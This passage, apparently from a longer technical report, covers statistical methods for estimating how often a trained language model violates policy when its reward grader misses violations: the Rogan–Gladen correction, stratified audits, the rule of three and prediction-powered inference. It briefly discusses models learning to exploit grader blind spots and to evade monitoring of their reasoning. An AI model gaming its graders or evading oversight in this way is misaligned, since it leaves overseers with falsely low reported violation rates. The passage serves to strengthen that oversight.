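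OpenAI describes Safety Reasoner as a check on deployed systems and gpt-oss-safeguard as a tool that developers can use in their own safety pipelines. It doesn't say that either grader supplies training rewards. Its main reasoning models learn the policies through a separate training method, deliberative alignment. Safe-completions builds on that method and uses reward models that also apply written policies, but Yuan and colleagues don't say that these models are Safety Reasoner.

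### Missing error rates

The most useful figure for this kind of training would be the share of violations in the trained generator's outputs that the reward grader missed. Mu and colleagues don't report it, and it isn't in the main text of Yuan and colleagues' safe-completions paper. Both teams had people rate outputs from the trained generators. Mu and colleagues could have run the reward grader on the same responses and counted the disagreements. In the same comparison for Yuan and colleagues, some disagreements would reflect differences over policy instead of grader errors, because their reviewers used their own idea of safety.

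Both papers also present human and automatic results side by side but don't use the human ratings to correct the automatic rates. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses language models to grade how safely these models behave as chatbots. On a set of difficult conversations about non-violent crime, the graders rated 67.4% of the larger model's responses as not unsafe. The report gives no error rate for the graders, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

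Qwen's report on Qwen3Guard has the same gap, but Qwen published the classifier that supplied its reward, so outsiders can run a similar experiment and have people check the responses that the classifier passes. They can't test the actual reward grader in either of OpenAI's two methods. Mu and colleagues released their grading prompts and the code for fitting the weights, so others can at least try the method with a different model.

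OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally scored the model's written reasoning in training runs for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a September 2026 guideline that automated graders should not see this reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it.

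OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk. A safety case could include a grader's miss rate on outputs from each stage of training.

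The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they can examine model checkpoints, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models incentives to subvert their developers' intentions, and plans to publish a report. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's findings would not by themselves show how many ordinary policy violations a reward grader missed.

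## Estimating the true violation rate from surrogate scores and a small audit

The share of outputs that the surrogate flags includes its false alarms and leaves out its misses, so it can be far above or below the true violation rate. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to measure how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to language-model judges.

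### Correcting the flagged rate

Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $s$ the surrogate's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The surrogate flags a share $s$ of the violating outputs and a share $f$ of the compliant ones, so the flagged rate is

$$q = s\,v + f\,(1-v) = f + (s-f)\,v.$$

Solving for $v$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$v = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this form to estimate how often a model fails. In the first example, the surrogate flagged 5.85% of 10,000 outputs, with a recall $s$ of 90% and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 5%. The correction gives 0.85 / 85, or 1%, which is the true rate. If $s$ and $f$ are equal, the surrogate flags violations and compliant outputs at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero.

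In practice, developers have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from labelled outputs. With $N$ scored outputs, $m$ labelled violations and $r$ labelled compliant outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{s(1-s)\,v^2}{m} + \frac{f(1-f)(1-v)^2}{r}\right].$$

When violations are rare, $v^2$ is very small and the last term usually dominates. Suppose the surrogate flags 1.2% of outputs and has a recall of 85%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the corrected violation rate is 0.24%. It doubles to 0.48% if the false-alarm rate is 0.8%, and falls to zero if it is 1.2%. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 labelled compliant outputs, more than a small audit would provide.

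*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to results from a rapid HIV test. Twelve of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

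Small samples can produce impossible results, such as negative violation rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that depended on it were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Such a zero means that false alarms could account for all the flags, not that there are no violations.

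The correction also fails if the surrogate flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored customer transactions handled by a language model. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in it. With $q = 0$, the corrected rate can't be above zero, whatever the judge's recall.

### Error rates from an earlier generator

Training can make a correct formula misleading. Take the surrogate that flags 1.2% of outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 85% measured before training. The estimate is

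$$\frac{0.012-0.010}{0.85-0.010} = 0.24\%.$$

If training has since cut recall to 30%, the true rate is

$$\frac{0.012-0.010}{0.30-0.010} = 0.69\%,$$

nearly three times as high. The flagged rate is the same in both cases, so the surrogate's verdicts can't reveal the difference. The developer has to measure the error rates again on the trained generator's outputs.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how far a verifier's estimate of the error rate can fall below the true rate. A small model answered school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o mini accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one. A teacher model replaced the rejected answers, and the small model was fine-tuned on the replacements over several rounds. Judged by GPT-4o mini, the error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged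 from 14% to 32%. Without the fine-tuning, the true rate stayed near 13%, so the training had made the small model worse, and none of the figures computed from the verifier's judgments revealed the decline.

This was a single training run on mathematics, without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that safety training has the same effect. But the gap is probably much larger than chance differences between runs would produce.

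The verifier's errors also depended on which model wrote the answers. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, so the same verifier's recall on errors was 88% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger. Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers in reinforcement learning, also concludes that verifiers' error rates change over time, but it calls this a hypothesis for checkers that compare an answer with a known solution.

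Comparisons between two generators are especially prone to error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma ($s - f = 0.09$) than for Qwen ($s - f = 0.38$). Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

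A developer who uses one set of error rates to compare a generator before and after training makes the same assumption. Estimating separate rates avoids the bias but may leave too few labels for each estimate. In Fiedler's biology test, the interval with separate rates ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

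### Auditing flagged and unflagged outputs

Measuring recall again means finding the violations that the surrogate missed, and those are all among the unflagged outputs. A developer who has people label a random sample of these outputs can estimate the violation rate directly, without the Rogan–Gladen formula. In a stratified audit, people label one random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones. Suppose a trained generator has written 100,000 outputs:

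| | Outputs | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 600 | 3 (0.5%) | 495 |
| Total | 100,000 | 800 | 163 | 1,295 |

The estimated violation rate is 1.3%, somewhat higher than the 1.0% that the surrogate flagged. Let $W_g$ be the share of outputs in group $g$, $a_g$ the share of its labelled outputs that violate the policy, and $n_g$ the number labelled. The estimate and its standard error are

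$$\hat v = \sum_g W_g\,a_g, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}}.$$

The flagged group contributes 0.03 percentage points to the standard error, and the unflagged group contributes 0.29. The squares of these contributions add up to the variance, so about 99% of the variance comes from the unflagged outputs. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.7% to 1.9%.

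That interval is probably too low at both ends. Violations among the flagged outputs alone make up about 0.8% of all outputs, so a total violation rate of 0.7% is hardly possible. The formula assumes a symmetric error, which is a poor approximation for a count of three. Using an exact binomial interval for the unflagged group gives a total rate of about 0.9% to 2.2%.

The audit also provides new error rates for the surrogate. The surrogate caught an estimated 800 of 1,295 violations, a recall of 62%, though the exact interval for the unflagged group allows anything from about 36% to 89%. Its false-alarm rate is 0.2%. With these two rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same 1.3%. The stratified audit has the advantage of measuring the probability of a violation within the flagged and unflagged groups. Medical statisticians call these probabilities predictive values, which *A tutorial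 in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines for positive and negative tests. Estimating the violation rate from them requires no division by $s - f$, so a weak surrogate can't inflate the errors, and the estimate can't be negative.

At 25 seconds per output, one rater can finish the 800 labels in less than six hours. Labelling 800 outputs drawn at random from the whole set would give an interval of ±0.78 percentage points instead of the stratified audit's ±0.56, and matching that precision would take about 1,560 labels. The best split of the 800 labels for these rates, about 43 flagged outputs and 757 unflagged ones, would narrow the stratified interval only slightly further, to ±0.51 points. Reaching ±0.2 points with 200 flagged outputs would require labelling about 5,100 unflagged ones.

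A developer can also divide the unflagged outputs by score. Suppose 400 of the 495 misses are among 5,000 outputs with borderline scores, and the other 95 are among the 94,000 with clearly passing scores. Giving 187 of the 600 labels to the borderline group and 413 to the other group would narrow the interval to about ±0.35 points.

However, the confidently passed group needs particular care after training, because the reward favours violations that score low. If the group has 95 misses in 94,000 outputs, an audit of 413 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time, and the formula above would then give an uncertainty of zero for the group.

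### When people find no violations

If the true rate is $v$, the chance that $n$ random outputs contain no violation is $(1-v)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

$$(1-v)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If people find no violations in 300 random outputs, the rule of three lets the developer say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%.

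| Upper bound | Random outputs without a violation | Time for one rater at 25 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 21 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 208 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 2,083 hours |

A generator usually needs a violation rate much lower than the bound to pass such a test. If 0.05% of its outputs violate the policy, 3,000 random outputs have only a 22% chance of containing no violations.

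In a stratified audit, the rule applies within each group. If reviewers had found no violations among the 600 unflagged outputs, up to 0.5% of the unflagged group could still be violations. Adding the 0.8% from the flagged group gives a possible total of about 1.3%, the same as the point estimate when reviewers found three violations that the classifier had missed.

### Prediction-powered inference

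A stratified audit uses only the surrogate's pass or flag. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the predicted probability itself. Angelopoulos and several colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved it later that year. Let $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_N$ be unlabelled outputs and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ a random sample with human labels $y_i$. For a violation rate, the estimate is

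$$\hat v_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - p(x_i)\big).$$

The estimated violation rate is the surrogate's average score over all outputs plus its average error on the labelled sample, where the error is the human label minus the score. Suppose the average score is 0.90% over 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 800, people find 10 violations, or 1.25%, and the average score is 0.85%. The surrogate was 0.40 percentage points too low on the sample, so the estimate is 0.90% + 0.40%, or 1.30%.

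The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor. On average, the first term equals $\mathbb{E}[p]$ and the second equals $v - \mathbb{E}[p]$, so their sum is $v$ for any function $p$. The proof requires that the labelled sample is a random draw from the same outputs and that the surrogate wasn't fitted to those labels. It doesn't require calibration or a particular recall, so PPI remains unbiased after training changes the surrogate's errors, provided the labels are new.

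Accuracy does affect the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-p)}{n}.$$

With human labels alone, the variance of the estimate would be $\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$. If $N$ is large, PPI needs fewer labels for the same precision only when $y - p$ varies less than $y$. When violations are rare, a surrogate with many false alarms makes $y - p$ vary more than $y$, because each false alarm adds an error to an output whose label is 0.

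Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this problem with a weight $\lambda$ on the surrogate's contribution:

$$\hat v_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(\tilde x_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,p)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the surrogate. The best weight, $\lambda^*$, falls towards zero as the surrogate gets worse, so with large samples PPI++ is essentially never less precise than an estimate from the labels alone. If there are far more unlabelled than labelled outputs, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between score and label, so halving that number requires a correlation of about 0.71.

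The next table applies these formulas to three surrogates from earlier examples, using their pass/fail verdicts as the score.

| Surrogate | True violation rate | Variance of plain PPI, relative to labels alone | Labels saved by PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 62%, false alarms 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.54 times | 49% |
| Recall 90%, false alarms 5% | 1.0% | 4.9 times | 13% |
| Same surrogate after training, recall 47% | 0.19% | 26 times | 0.7% |

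The surrogate with the higher recall saves far fewer labels, because its false alarms greatly outnumber the violations. Once training has removed most of the violations that surrogate could detect, using it saves almost no labels. For the surrogate in the first row, PPI++ is about as precise as the stratified audit with the same 800 labels. Scores that distinguish borderline outputs from clear ones could save more labels than these verdicts do.

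### Savings with language-model judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to language-model judges. It adds a confidence interval and a method for dividing the human labels between correct and incorrect answers to shorten the interval.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) then compared this correction with PPI. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' responses. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predicted these choices for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. The estimators used the human choices for a random tenth of the comparisons. Chen and colleagues repeated the random split 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals for the share of comparisons that one model in the pair won.

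| Method | Average width of the interval | How often it contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | Not comparable | Never, in three of six cases |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly more than 90% |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 | About 90% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a share that must lie between 0 and 1. PPI++ gave intervals about a third as wide from the same labels. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with large samples, plain PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and that no standard estimator can improve on PPI++ when both labels and verdicts are yes or no.

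These results compare ways of using a judge, but a developer also needs to know whether to use one at all. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges didn't visibly reduce the number of labels needed in this test. This isn't surprising, because the judges were weak. Their $s - f$ was between 0.14 and 0.46, which by the formula above should reduce the number of labels needed by 2% to 22% even under ideal conditions. A violation surrogate that separates the two classes better could reduce the number further.

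PPI++ can also be wrong when the judge is weak. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, and the 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not contain it.

### What no correction repairs

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Each unflagged output in the stratified audit represents 165 outputs, so if the raters disagree about one of the three misses, the estimated rate changes by 0.165 percentage points depending on whose label is used. If raters wrongly called 0.5% of compliant outputs violations, they would find three "violations" among 600 unflagged outputs even if the surrogate had missed nothing, and the true rate would be 0.8% instead of 1.3%. If raters disagree as often as Lee and colleagues' annotators did, a developer can at least report both the rate of outputs that every rater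 calls a violation and the rate of outputs that any rater does.

Rechecking the three misses takes little work, but it can only lower the estimate. Finding violations that the first rater overlooked would also require rereading a sample of the outputs that rater passed. Raters shouldn't see the surrogate's score. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form, which displayed the judge's verdict, could have drawn raters towards that verdict. In an audit, this bias would make the surrogate look more accurate than it is.

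Random audits and fixed test sets usually miss very rare violations. An audit of 3,000 outputs has a 3% chance of including a violation that occurs once in 100,000 outputs. Adversarial testing finds such violations faster but doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. The surrogate can help only if it gives some of them unusually high scores, and training tends to remove the high-scoring violations first.

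Using the same audit to choose a checkpoint and to estimate its violation rate can also give a misleading result. Suppose a developer audits 300 outputs from each of ten checkpoints and releases one with no violations. If every checkpoint breaks the policy in 1.2% of outputs, each has a 2.7% chance of showing no violations, but there is a 24% chance that at least one of the ten will show none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1% for a checkpoint whose true rate is 1.2%. Auditing a fresh sample from the chosen checkpoint avoids this error.

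The same applies to retraining the surrogate. A surrogate fitted closely to 800 audit labels makes almost no errors on those 800 outputs, so the PPI correction computed from them is close to zero, and the estimate is close to the surrogate's average. Developers therefore need one set of labels to retrain the surrogate and another to estimate the violation rate.

Training on corrections from random audits may also do little to reduce errors. Rajput and colleagues simulated a simple classifier as the student, with a verifier that accepted everything in one region of the inputs. Without audits, 25% of the delivered answers were wrong at the end of training. Checking a random 40% of items and training on the corrections lowered this only to 22%, because most of the checks fell where the verifier already worked. Using four verifiers with independent blind regions lowered it to 14%, but required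 four times as much verification. The exact figures depend on the simulation's design.

Using separate samples doesn't protect against the kinds of violations that raters miss, a weakness that the human ratings in Safe RLHF may also have had. If developers retrain the surrogate on each audit's labels and then train the generator against it, these violations can become more common while the reported rate falls.
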